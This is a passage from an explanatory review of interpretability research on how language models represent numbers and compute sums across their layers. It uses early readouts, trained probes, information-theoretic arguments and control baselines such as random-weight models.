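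So at the last position, the early layers have not yet determined even what kind of answer the model will give. The remaining layers can still use information about the question from other positions and overwrite what was patched in. The experiment does not test whether the chosen letter is correct, or what the early layers have computed at other positions. But the result fits poorly with the idea that the first layer already favors the right answer for the right reason, at least when the answer is a single letter.

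### When the result of a sum appears

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) follows bare arithmetic through two models. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers, is good at simple sums, while GPT-2 XL can barely do them. The prompts had the form "Please calculate 143 + 81 =". The small problems used numbers up to 99. The large ones used numbers up to 520, the limit below which both models have a single token for every whole number. Baeumel and colleagues applied the plain early readout after each attention step and each feed-forward step.

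| Problems | GPT-NeoX-20B correct | GPT-2 XL correct | Layers where the result emerges in GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small additions | 97% | 8% | from 26 |
| Large additions | 79% | 0% | 35–40 |
| Small subtractions | 100% | 6% | 25–30 |
| Large subtractions | 95% | 0% | 35–38 |

In GPT-NeoX-20B, the probability of number tokens after the feed-forward step rises sharply around layer 9. Baeumel and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has begun to recognise a numerical task, though the numbers predicted at that point are unrelated to the answer. For small additions, the correct result starts to emerge at layer 26, about 60% of the way up, and becomes the top prediction around layers 32 to 34. For large additions, it emerges about 80% of the way up, and no number is the top prediction until the last layer.

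GPT-2 XL ranks number tokens near the top much earlier, in its very first layer, but it gets almost every sum wrong. Baeumel and colleagues think the model is very unlikely to have understood the task by then, because it has not yet put the tokens in context. The first attention step can already bring the numbers to the equals sign, but the model can favor number tokens there without doing any arithmetic. In the middle and later layers, its top prediction gets closer in size to the correct result, then moves away again.

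The two models also differ in how they divide the work between attention and feed-forward steps. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the numbers from the problem appear as top predictions only after attention steps, on average around layer 21. This suggests that attention fetches the inputs and the feed-forward steps combine them. In GPT-2 XL, the readouts after the two kinds of step look much alike, and the problem's numbers appear after both. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that dividing the work is crucial for successful arithmetic, but a comparison of two models that also differ in size can't establish this.

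### Readouts that lag behind or run ahead

Information can be present in a model at an earlier layer than the one where a readout first shows it. In Baeumel and colleagues' readouts for large additions, the plus sign does not appear reliably until layer 37. They then ran the model on a sum such as "78 + 62 =" but replaced the output of one attention step at the last position with its output for "78 - 62 =". Because the prompts differ only in the operator, the swap could change only information about the operator. At layer 14, it lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%. Information about the operator had therefore reached the last position and begun to affect the answer 23 layers before "+" appeared reliably in the readout.

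The tuned lens can also lag. For three of their four models, Gupta and colleagues could use it to predict the layer at which patching began to change the kind of answer. In Llama-3-8B, the lens put the transition too late. By the middle layers the model had nearly gathered the answer options, but the lens still ranked some invalid answers highly, such as "neutral" on the sentiment test and sometimes a lower-case letter on MMLU. Their criterion required exactly the right tokens, so it missed a state that could already change the kind of answer when patched in.

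At other times the tuned lens shows an answer before the model has worked it out. The lens is trained only to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that it picks up early signs of the type of answer and then outputs the most likely token of that type. On one question, the model had to identify the planet Mars before it could give the colour red. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers and mostly didn't show "Mars".

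Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to a hidden state would change the final hidden states at the same position and later ones, and averages this effect over 1,000 texts. It does not learn to imitate the final prediction. The lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the words "arithmetic" and "math" appeared before any numerical result, much as number tokens appear before the correct sum in GPT-NeoX-20B.

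Researchers can measure how many layers after a finished result takes effect the readout shows it. They patch activations between two sums and compare the layer at which the patch changes the answer with the layer at which the readout shows the result. With a suitable lens, the two layers can match. In a three-step calculation, Gurnee and colleagues found by patching that the results took effect at the depths where the Jacobian lens showed them.

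No lens has yet produced a meaningful readout of the lowest layers. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the plain readout, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens almost never give the same top guess, and none of them gives a meaningful one. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or store such content in a form the Jacobian lens cannot read.

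### Likelihood scores at layer 1

The likelihood of a worked solution is a sum of readouts, one for each token. If the readout at layer 1 gives each token $v$ roughly the same probability $c(v)$ wherever it occurs, then the score of an option $o$ becomes

$$\log P_1(o \mid q) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log c(o_j).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the question $q$ or the order of the tokens. A solution with its sentences in reverse order would get the same score. If two solutions differed only in one number, the one with the higher-scoring number token would rank higher, whatever the problem was. The formula is an approximation, because the first layer of a real model also responds to the current token and can pick up a little context. But it shows how a layer could rank solutions consistently, and beat guessing on MPS-Rea, without comparing any of them with the problem.

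Such a score would favour different tokens depending on the readout. With the tuned lens, it would favour common words. Chen and colleagues probably used the plain readout, and Gupta and colleagues found that most of that readout's top guesses in the early layers come from outside the thousand most common tokens. They attribute this to the readout's failure to decode these layers, which produces mostly rare tokens because most of the vocabulary is rare. Chen and colleagues' first-layer scores may therefore reflect fairly arbitrary preferences for particular tokens.

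A rough calculation suggests that this could easily obscure reasoning. A bias of 4 bits in the average prediction implies an average divergence of at least 4 bits per token. If the first layer of LLaMA 2 were as biased as most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readout's errors alone would typically lower a solution's log-probability by about 20 bits or more relative to a solution five tokens shorter. By comparison, if a model gave a wrong number a thousandth of the right number's probability, the wrong number would lower a solution's log-probability by only about 10 bits.

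Belrose and colleagues also found that the statistical structure of the hidden states often changes sharply at the final layer, which could explain the jump in LLaMA 2 70B's MPS-Rea score at its last layer.

Tuned lenses for LLaMA 2 7B already exist, so researchers could rescore MPS-Rea with the first layer's lens. They could then repeat the scoring with every hidden state replaced by the average hidden state, so that the lens always receives the same input. If the accuracy stayed the same, the first layer's processing of the problem would have contributed nothing to it. A drop would show that the hidden states matter, though they might still carry only word-pair statistics.

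## What trained probes find in early and late layers

An early readout can detect only what already resembles a prediction of the next token. Researchers use probes to look for quantities that are part of a calculation but never appear in the output, such as a carry from one column of digits to the next. They usually train a separate probe for each layer and compare the scores to find the layer at which a quantity becomes readable.

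### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many inputs, saves the hidden state at one position after one layer, and labels each saved state with the quantity of interest. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, did this with addition problems in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one experiment, the label was whether the ones column produces a carry. For a hidden state $h$, the probe gives each possible label a probability:

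$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of weights per label, and $b$ has one constant per label. Before the softmax, each label's score is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, plus a constant. A probe for the ten digits has ten rows of 4,096 weights in this model. Training leaves the model itself alone and adjusts only $W$ and $b$, to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat p_i(y_i),$$

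where $y_i$ is the correct label of example $i$. The tuned lens learns to imitate the model's final prediction, but a probe learns from correct labels. It can therefore succeed on a problem that the model gets wrong.

For a quantity on a continuous scale, the probe outputs a single number instead. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) describes one that estimates the size of a number $x_i$ from the hidden state $h_i$ at the number's last token. Training minimises

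$$\sum_i (\log_2 x_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where the last term keeps the weights small.

A classifying probe is usually scored by its accuracy on examples left out of training. Guessing would get 50% for a carry that occurs half the time and 10% for ten equally common digits. The test examples also have to differ enough from the training examples. Otherwise a probe could memorise that hidden states containing 2, + and 3 go with the label 5, even if the model had not done the addition. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) never used the same calculation for both training and testing.

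Linear probes are popular because they can do little calculation of their own, but they can still add. If a hidden state holds the approximate sizes of two numbers, a linear probe can add them and output an approximate sum that the model never computed. It can't get the last digit of the sum this way, because that digit returns to 0 after 9.

### Numbers as positions on circles

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, looked for numbers below the first layer, in the embeddings. They used models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. Earlier work had found that such embeddings follow wave-like patterns. One can picture these as circles on which each number has a place. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ sits at

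$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right),$$

so two numbers share a place if they leave the same remainder when divided by $T$. With periods of 10, 100 and 1,000, for example, some numbers would have these angles:

| Number | Period 10 | Period 100 | Period 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375 | 180° | 270° | 135° |
| 376 | 216° | 273.6° | 135.4° |
| 385 | 180° | 306° | 138.6° |
| 475 | 180° | 270° | 171° |

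375 and 385 have the same angle on the first circle, and 375 and 376 are less than half a degree apart on the last. The three angles together identify the number. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) lists 2, 5, 10 and 100 as typical periods in language models.

An ordinary classifier would not work here, because each number has only one embedding and a classifier can't learn a label it has never seen. Kadlčík and colleagues got around this by building the waves into the probe. For an embedding $x$, every candidate number $n$ receives the score

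$$(W_{\text{out}}\, s(n)) \cdot (W_{\text{in}}\, x),$$

and the highest score wins. The list $s(n)$ contains fixed sine and cosine values for $n$, and training adjusts only the two matrices. Since $s(42)$ is known in advance, the probe can recognise the embedding of 42 even if that token was missing from the training set.

This probe was almost perfectly accurate for nearly every model on numbers it wasn't trained on. It did better than probes built for a linear or binary encoding of numbers, and its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings. For Llama 3 1B, its only errors were on 0, 4, 977 and 999.

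The exception was OLMo 2 32B. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern, and the probe mostly could not read its numbers. It still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, compared with 0.24% for Llama 3 8B. The model must represent numbers accurately in some other form, so a probe's failure does not prove that information is missing.

Kadlčík and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the waves. They adjusted the embeddings of the four misread numbers in Llama 3 1B to fit the pattern, and the error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. In Llama 3 8B, however, only 8% of the wrong additions and none of the wrong subtractions involved a number that the probe misread. The other errors must have arisen later, when the model combined the numbers.

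Training puts this information into the embeddings, and *Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows with small models that the pattern depends on what the training task requires.

### Digits and longer numbers

LLaMA 2, the model used for the claim about the first layer, splits numbers into single digits, as Mistral 7B does. It has no token for 375, so LLaMA 2's embeddings can hold only the values of the separate digits. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) studied both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which has tokens for numbers up to 999.

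When Llama 3 8B adds several numbers and should get 833, it is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. About 80% of its errors affect a single digit of the answer, often not the last one. These errors suggested to Levy and Geva that the model handles each digit separately. To test this, they trained a probe for each digit of the number, which maps the hidden state at the number's last token to a point on a circle with ten positions. They used the numbers up to 2,000 and kept 200 of them for testing.

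The probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layer 3 and all higher layers. The researchers left out the lowest layers because a model needs several layers to combine a number's tokens. When they wrote the numbers in base 5 instead of base 10, accuracy was about 70%, and in most other bases it was below 20%.

A probe that placed the whole number on one large circle was right less than 1% of the time. This is consistent with the near-perfect results of Kadlčík and colleagues. With 2,000 positions on a single circle, neighbouring numbers are only 0.18 degrees apart, whereas a combination of circles can be precise without such fine distinctions. Circles with different periods also encode numbers in much the same way as circles for individual digits. For example, the circle with period 100 puts 375 at 270°, and a circle for the tens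 digit puts its 7 at 252°.

Levy and Geva then changed a digit inside Llama 3 8B. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, rotated the model's representation of one digit by half a circle, which should turn the 7 into a 2 and make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer for 10% to 15% of the numbers, depending on the digit, and came close for about half. A random replacement would give the intended answer 0.1% of the time. The model therefore uses this circular code for digits, although it may also represent the number in other ways.

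Trained probes can recover numbers from layers throughout a model. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues trained wave-based probes at every layer of six models, using numbers in ordinary text about topics such as medicine and cooking. Accuracy was above 90% in most cases. Nearly all scores below 80% came from the first or last layer, where information about the number is spread over many more features and mixed with information about language. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained at one middle layer also worked at distant layers, which the researchers attribute mainly to the residual stream.

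When a number takes several tokens, the last token's hidden state also holds information about the earlier ones. Štefánik and colleagues recovered the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy in the same Llama model, but accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens. A tuned lens recovered earlier tokens at most about half the time, so with that method alone, much of this information would have seemed absent.

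### Selecting the relevant statements

An early attempt to find multi-step reasoning with probes used attention patterns instead of hidden states. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on two question sets, ProofWriter and ARC. In ProofWriter, the model must judge whether a statement is true given a set of facts and rules. ARC contains science questions for middle-school students.

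For every question, the researchers recorded how strongly the tokens of the question attend to each given statement. They then classified each pattern by comparing it with the most similar labelled patterns. One classifier had to tell which statements are needed for the answer. Another had to tell at which step of the reasoning each needed statement comes in. Both scores have the form

$$S = \frac{F - F_{\text{random}}}{1 - F_{\text{random}}},$$

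where $F$ measures how well the classifier does and $F_{\text{random}}$ is the same measure for a model with random weights. A score of 0 means that training the model made no difference, and a score of 1 is perfect.

On both ProofWriter and ARC, the score for selecting statements stopped rising at layer 2, while the score for ordering them rose until the middle layers. This is the closest any probe result comes to showing reasoning in the lowest layers. But selection on ProofWriter was often poor, with a final score of 45% for four statements and only 9% for 24. On ARC it was about 97%. Layer 2 may also have been higher up in the original model, because Hou and colleagues had first removed 13 to 15 of its 32 layers, which it did not need for the task.

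Selecting a statement may not take much reasoning either. The needed statements often share words with the question, and attention can pick out matching words directly from the embeddings. A similar shortcut exists in Hou and colleagues' other experiment, which trained the 12-layer GPT-2 to find, for example, the third-smallest of 16 numbers. The lowest layers already attended mostly to the three smallest numbers, which a single attention step can do by giving more weight to embeddings of small numbers. The model did not pick out the third-smallest until layer 10. When the team removed the 10% of attention components that focused most on numbers of a particular size, accuracy dropped sharply, so the early selection was useful.

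### The parts of a sum

Yan used prompts of the form "Calculate: 66+75 = " and trained probes on the last token, a space, at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before the first layer, this token carries no information about the numbers, like the equals sign in mental math.

The easiest task was to tell whether the first of two numbers was larger than, smaller than, or equal to the second. This is about the simplest task that requires both numbers, yet linear probes in the lowest layers did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Accuracy peaked around layer 10 for two-digit numbers, and around layer 14 when Yan tested the same probes on four-digit numbers.

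Carries came next, with probe accuracy climbing steadily from around layer 14 and close to perfect by layer 19 for the ones, tens and hundreds columns. In another task, the probe had to choose among ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509, so a rough estimate of the sum would not help. Accuracy stayed near the guessing rate of 10% up to layer 8, rose slowly, then jumped between layers 16 and 19.

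Probes for the individual digits of the sum reached stable, high accuracy only after about layer 28. A probe trained on the hundreds digit of sums also worked on other operations, with peak accuracies of about 90% for subtraction and 80% for multiplication. The plain early readout first ranked the correct answer highest between layers 23 and 32, most often at layer 29.

Yan interprets the results as four stages: the structure of the problem, the core computation, the digits of the result and the output. The order of the middle two is doubtful, because a hidden state that separates 503 from 504 at layer 19 must already contain the last digit in some form. The digit probes also had a harder task, since they had to work for all three-digit sums. The first version of Yan's paper lists 1,000 problems for this task, compared with 4,000 for each group of ten neighbouring sums. A probe trained on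 fewer problems may work only when the signal is clearer.

In other models too, the inputs to a calculation can reach the right position long before a readable result appears, or even without one. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, probes reached 80% accuracy on the sums and carries of three or four numbers from about layer 24, while the early readout showed nothing meaningful until layer 30. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* describes a Llama 3.2 1B model with additional training on arithmetic. At the position where the answer begins, a linear probe could recover the last digit of each number being added, but hardly ever the last digit of the sum. Adding a numerical training objective made the sum's last digit easy to recover.

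Information can also become harder for probes to read in later layers. Yan's carry scores dipped after layer 19. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) found that a linear probe could read the final number of a sequence very accurately, but less so after layer 8. This is probably because the number becomes mixed with other information. A higher probe score in a lower layer therefore doesn't mean that layer is better at mathematics.

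### Before and during written reasoning

Kudo and colleagues tested whether models work out the answer to a multi-step problem while reading the question or only while writing the solution. They used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", in which all values are single digits. The models saw three solved examples and then wrote out their own steps, and nearly all the models solved close to 100% of the problems. The researchers trained a probe for every combination of token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. They counted a value as present once a probe's accuracy exceeded 90% at any layer.

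In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe on the question got B right 50.5% of the time and A 17.9%. Once the model was writing its steps, accuracy for both reached 100%. The pattern was the same in all nine models, which range from 3 to 34 billion parameters. On the question, the best accuracy ranged from 29% to 67% for B and from 18% to 26% for A. Five of the nine models had exactly 17.8% for A, which suggests that their probes always predicted the most common digit. By contrast, when the question stated a value directly, as in "B = 2", probes read it with 100% accuracy before the written steps.

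Kudo and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-7B by patching activations for one equation and four layers at a time. Patching the written steps often changed the final answer, while patching the question had only a limited effect.

A model can do more of the calculation before it writes than the low scores on the question suggest. When the examples gave only the final answer, Qwen2.5-7B still solved 77.8% of the problems. The best probes on the question now reached 69% for B and 41% for A. Once the model began its answer, they reached about 80% for both, even though it never wrote down B. The model can therefore do much of this two-step calculation internally, but it does less of it in advance when the examples lead it to write out the steps.

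In MPS-Rea, the solutions already contain the intermediate results, so probes could find those numbers without the model having calculated anything.

### Whether a problem has a solution

Judging whether a problem can be solved is closer to judging reasoning. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) used 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 altered versions with missing or contradictory information. They trained linear probes on seven models to predict whether a problem is solvable, and a separate set to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable in its response.

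They report AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random example from one class above a random example from the other. Random guessing gives 0.5, even when the classes differ in size. For actual solvability, the scores at the chosen layers ranged from 0.655 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.872 in a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason in writing. The model's own verdict was easier to predict, with scores from 0.831 to 0.937. In most models, both scores peaked in the middle to late layers. The chosen layer was 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 18 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and 36 of 48 in Qwen3-30B.

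Xiros and colleagues gave the probes hidden states from 20 tokens spread over the model's written response, so the signal could come from reasoning the model had already written out. The signal also does not necessarily affect what the model does. When they shifted the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B in the directions the probes had found, the models were no more likely to call a problem unsolvable. The same intervention did make two Qwen3 models more likely to do so.

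### The order from bottom to top

The studies use different criteria for when a quantity is readable, so small differences in this table mean little. Percentages give the layer as a share of the model's depth.

| Quantity | Model | Depth | Criterion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a number with its own token | Llama 3, Phi 4, most OLMo 2 models | 0% (embeddings) | Near-perfect accuracy | Kadlčík and colleagues |
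| Digits of a number up to 2,000 | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | By about 9% | High accuracy at layer 3 | Levy and Geva |
| Statements needed for an answer | LLaMA 7B | About 11% of the layers kept | Score stops rising | Hou and colleagues |
| Which of two numbers is larger | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 31–44% | Peak accuracy | Yan |
| Order of the reasoning steps | LLaMA 7B | Middle layers | Score stops rising | Hou and colleagues |
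| Whether a problem is solvable | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 | 50–75% | Best layer | Xiros and colleagues |
| Carries, and the exact sum among ten neighbours | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 59% | Close to perfect accuracy | Yan |
| Sum and carries of three or four numbers | Qwen3-4B | 67% | 80% accuracy | *The Shape of Addition* |
| Each digit of a sum | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88% | Stable, high accuracy | Yan |
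| Answer to a two-step problem, before written steps | Nine models | No layer | 90% accuracy | Kudo and colleagues |

Quantities that a model can copy or look up are readable in the embeddings or the lowest layers, but those it has to compute from several tokens mostly become readable much later, from the middle layers onward. Part of this delay comes from where researchers place their probes. Before a result reaches the last token, it could exist at another position or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Even so, the order supports the view that the lowest layers mainly represent numbers and gather relevant text, while higher layers do the calculation.

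None of these studies trained a probe to tell sound solutions from faulty ones at the first layer of LLaMA 2. The closest early result is the selection of relevant statements. In the problem about monkeys and bananas, selecting the right statements would still leave the number of remaining piles to be calculated.

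## How to read a difference between bottom and top layers

A higher layer cannot hold more information about the answer than the layers below it, even though probe accuracy and many other layer scores tend to rise with depth. Each layer computes its hidden states from those of the layer below, using weights that are the same for every problem, so it cannot add information that distinguishes one problem from another.

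### Information cannot grow with depth

The general rule is the data-processing inequality. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$, and no function $t$ can increase it:

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

Let $X$ be $h_l$, the hidden states of all tokens after layer $l$. Let $t$ be the next layer and $Y$ the correct answer. Then

$$I(h_L;Y) \le \dots \le I(h_1;Y) \le I(h_0;Y).$$

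The embeddings in $h_0$ contain the whole problem, which determines the answer, so no layer can add information about the answer. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies the same argument to grammar and concludes that it makes no sense to search a model's hidden states for more grammatical information than the sentence contains.

A single token position can gain information from other positions through attention, as the equals sign does in "42 + 20 - 15 =". *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for randomly chosen starting weights, two different prompts lead to different hidden states at the last token with probability one, and that ordinary training does not change this. The team also compared 100,000 prompts with one another, about 5 billion pairs, and found no match at any layer of the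 models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two most similar hidden states were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway up and 0.620 after the last.

If every problem produces a different hidden state, that state determines the problem and therefore the answer. In this sense, the first layer of practically any model "contains the answer", even if the weights are random, so this is not evidence of mathematical ability. Nikolaou and colleagues also conclude that when a probe fails to find information, the information is still present in the hidden state.

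### Usable information

What can grow is the amount of information that a given method can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal them, but it is almost useless until someone decrypts it. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. A predictor $f$ takes an input $x$ and gives each possible answer $y$ a probability $f[x](y)$. The remaining uncertainty is the average loss of the best allowed predictor:

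$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

The usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces this loss,

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X),$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the average loss of the best allowed predictor that receives no input. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, processing can increase it. As *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, this does not violate the data-processing inequality, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

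A toy case shows how large the effect can be. Take two random digits $a$ and $b$, and let $Y$ be the last digit of their sum. Suppose attention has copied both digits into one hidden state, which is then the sum of a vector for $a$ and a vector for $b$. A linear probe on this state gives each label $k$ a score of the form

$$s_k = u_k(a) + v_k(b).$$

If $a$ stays fixed while $b$ runs from 0 to 9, the correct label takes each value from 0 to 9 exactly once, so its average $u$ term equals the average over all ten labels. The same is true of the $v$ term when $b$ stays fixed and $a$ varies. Over all 100 pairs, the correct label's average score therefore equals the average score of all ten labels. The probe's loss is lowest when it gives every label a probability of 10%, as it would without any input.

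Next, we add a feed-forward step that has one unit for each of the 100 pairs and writes the last digit of the sum into the hidden state. A linear probe can now read that digit perfectly.

| Hidden state | Mutual information with the last digit | Usable by a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Both digits, stored separately | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |
| After one further step | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |

The first row resembles the result for the Llama 3.2 1B model with extra arithmetic training. In that model, a linear probe could recover the last digit of each number being added, but hardly ever the last digit of the sum.

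Usable information also depends on the probe. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares two kinds of probe on DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. Both predict the model's final answer to multiple-choice questions. At layer 32, a linear probe was right 32% of the time, while a probe that uses attention to combine hidden states was right 88% of the time. An attention probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, so the original attention probe was probably reading the answer from the hidden states rather than solving the questions itself.

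An early readout is much more restrictive than either, since it allows only one predictor, the model's own output step.

### Four readings of a small gap

On a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions with four options each, guessing would get 25%, the bottom layer 40% and the top layer 43%. This pattern resembles that of LLaMA 2 7B on MPS-Rea, where the first layer scored 44.8% and the last 47.0%, against roughly 20% for guessing.

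Perhaps every layer has the ability. If a layer solves a share $p$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{4},$$

so the bottom layer would be solving 20% of the questions and the top layer 24%. Chen and colleagues read their own results in roughly this way.

Perhaps no layer is capable of mathematical reasoning. The bottom and top layers might both favor options with a certain length or wording, which happen to be correct about 40% of the time.

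It is also possible that the bottom layer works out as many answers as the top layer, but in a form that the output step cannot use. Its 40% would then come from surface cues and the top layer's 43% from reasoning, and the two scores would be close by coincidence.

Finally, the questions may be too hard for every layer, in which case they would not reveal a top layer's ability to solve simpler problems. Chen and colleagues' two explanations, too little mathematics in the training data and too little ability in the model, are both of this kind. But difficulty alone would leave both layers at 25%, so something else, such as surface cues, must account for the other 15 points.

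Three checks can distinguish these readings. The first extends the altered monkey problem to four versions of each question, with each of the four options correct in exactly one version. A layer whose choice doesn't depend on the question is then right on one version in four, whatever cue it uses. The versions must not give the answer away through shared words or numbers, or a layer could succeed by matching them. The second check replaces the output step with a trained readout, and the third uses easier questions. The table adds the checks one at a time and lists the bottom-layer and top-layer scores expected under each reading.

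| Reading | Original test | Four versions | Trained readout added | Easier questions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer has the ability | 40%, 43% | 40%, 43% | 40%, 43% | 60%, 63% |
| No layer has it, and surface cues carry the score | 40%, 43% | 25%, 25% | 25%, 25% | 25%, 25% |
| The readout misses it in the bottom layer | 40%, 43% | 25%, 43% | 43%, 43% | 63%, 63% |
| The questions are too hard for every layer | 40%, 43% | 25%, 25% | 25%, 25% | 25%, 63% |

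If the bottom layer still scores 40% on the four versions, surface features of the options cannot be the reason. If it falls to 25%, a trained readout can show whether the ability was there in another form. If both layers still score 25% with a trained readout, only easier questions can show whether the test is too hard or the model cannot do the task at all. In real results, surface cues could decide some questions while difficulty limits others.

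A trained readout may learn to do part of the task itself, so researchers use several controls to find out how much of a probe's success comes from the model.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 tags. A word keeps its label wherever it appears. "Cat" might always count as a verb, for instance. Nothing about grammar helps with this task, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

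$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

One study tested ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word representations. At the first layer, a linear probe identified 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network identified 97.3% of the real tags, but it also learned 92.8% of the random ones. The network's high accuracy on the real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

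The control also changed the comparison between layers. These are the results for the linear probe:

| Hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers above ELMo's word representations | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes predict parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second, but this may not mean that the first layer represents grammar better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the difference may arise because words are easier to identify from the first layer, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech. Number recognition could similarly raise a probe's accuracy on arithmetic in the lowest layers, since numbers are easiest to recognise near the embeddings. A control for a probe that predicts the last digit of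 a sum could assign a fixed random digit to each first number and train the probe to predict that digit instead.

Low selectivity does not always mean that the probe is too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that got 74% on random tags and would therefore count as the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. A random tag depends on the identity of its word, which the hidden state contains.

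A control should rule out the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a written solution will recover the answer. Patching succeeds more often with hidden states from earlier positions in the solution, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One of the controls shuffles the labels only among hidden states from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels did better than this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

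### Untrained weights

Another control runs the same probe on a model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trains probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the hidden states of BERT, an early Google language model, and of 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. Random layers still preserve much of the information about which words a review contains, which helps a probe classify it.

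A more informative comparison for the lowest layers keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers above them. The paper does this with Pythia 160M, using probes that predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after all the random layers, while the trained layers raised it slightly. If the first layer had been compared only with guessing, it would have seemed to encode a lot of geography, but nearly all of that information came from the embeddings. Researchers who probe for numbers need the same comparison, since some models' embeddings already identify numbers almost perfectly.

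Some probes pass this control easily. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B separated true statements about animals from false ones with an AUC of 1.0. With random weights, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.58.

Random layers can even do arithmetic if they receive the right inputs. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embeddings and the output step of models with two random layers. The models got 100% on finding the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 199, and on adding two ten-digit numbers written with their digits in reverse order.

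| What they trained | Remainder of a sum | Ten-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and output step | 100% | 100% |
| Output step only | 0.4% | 27.3% |

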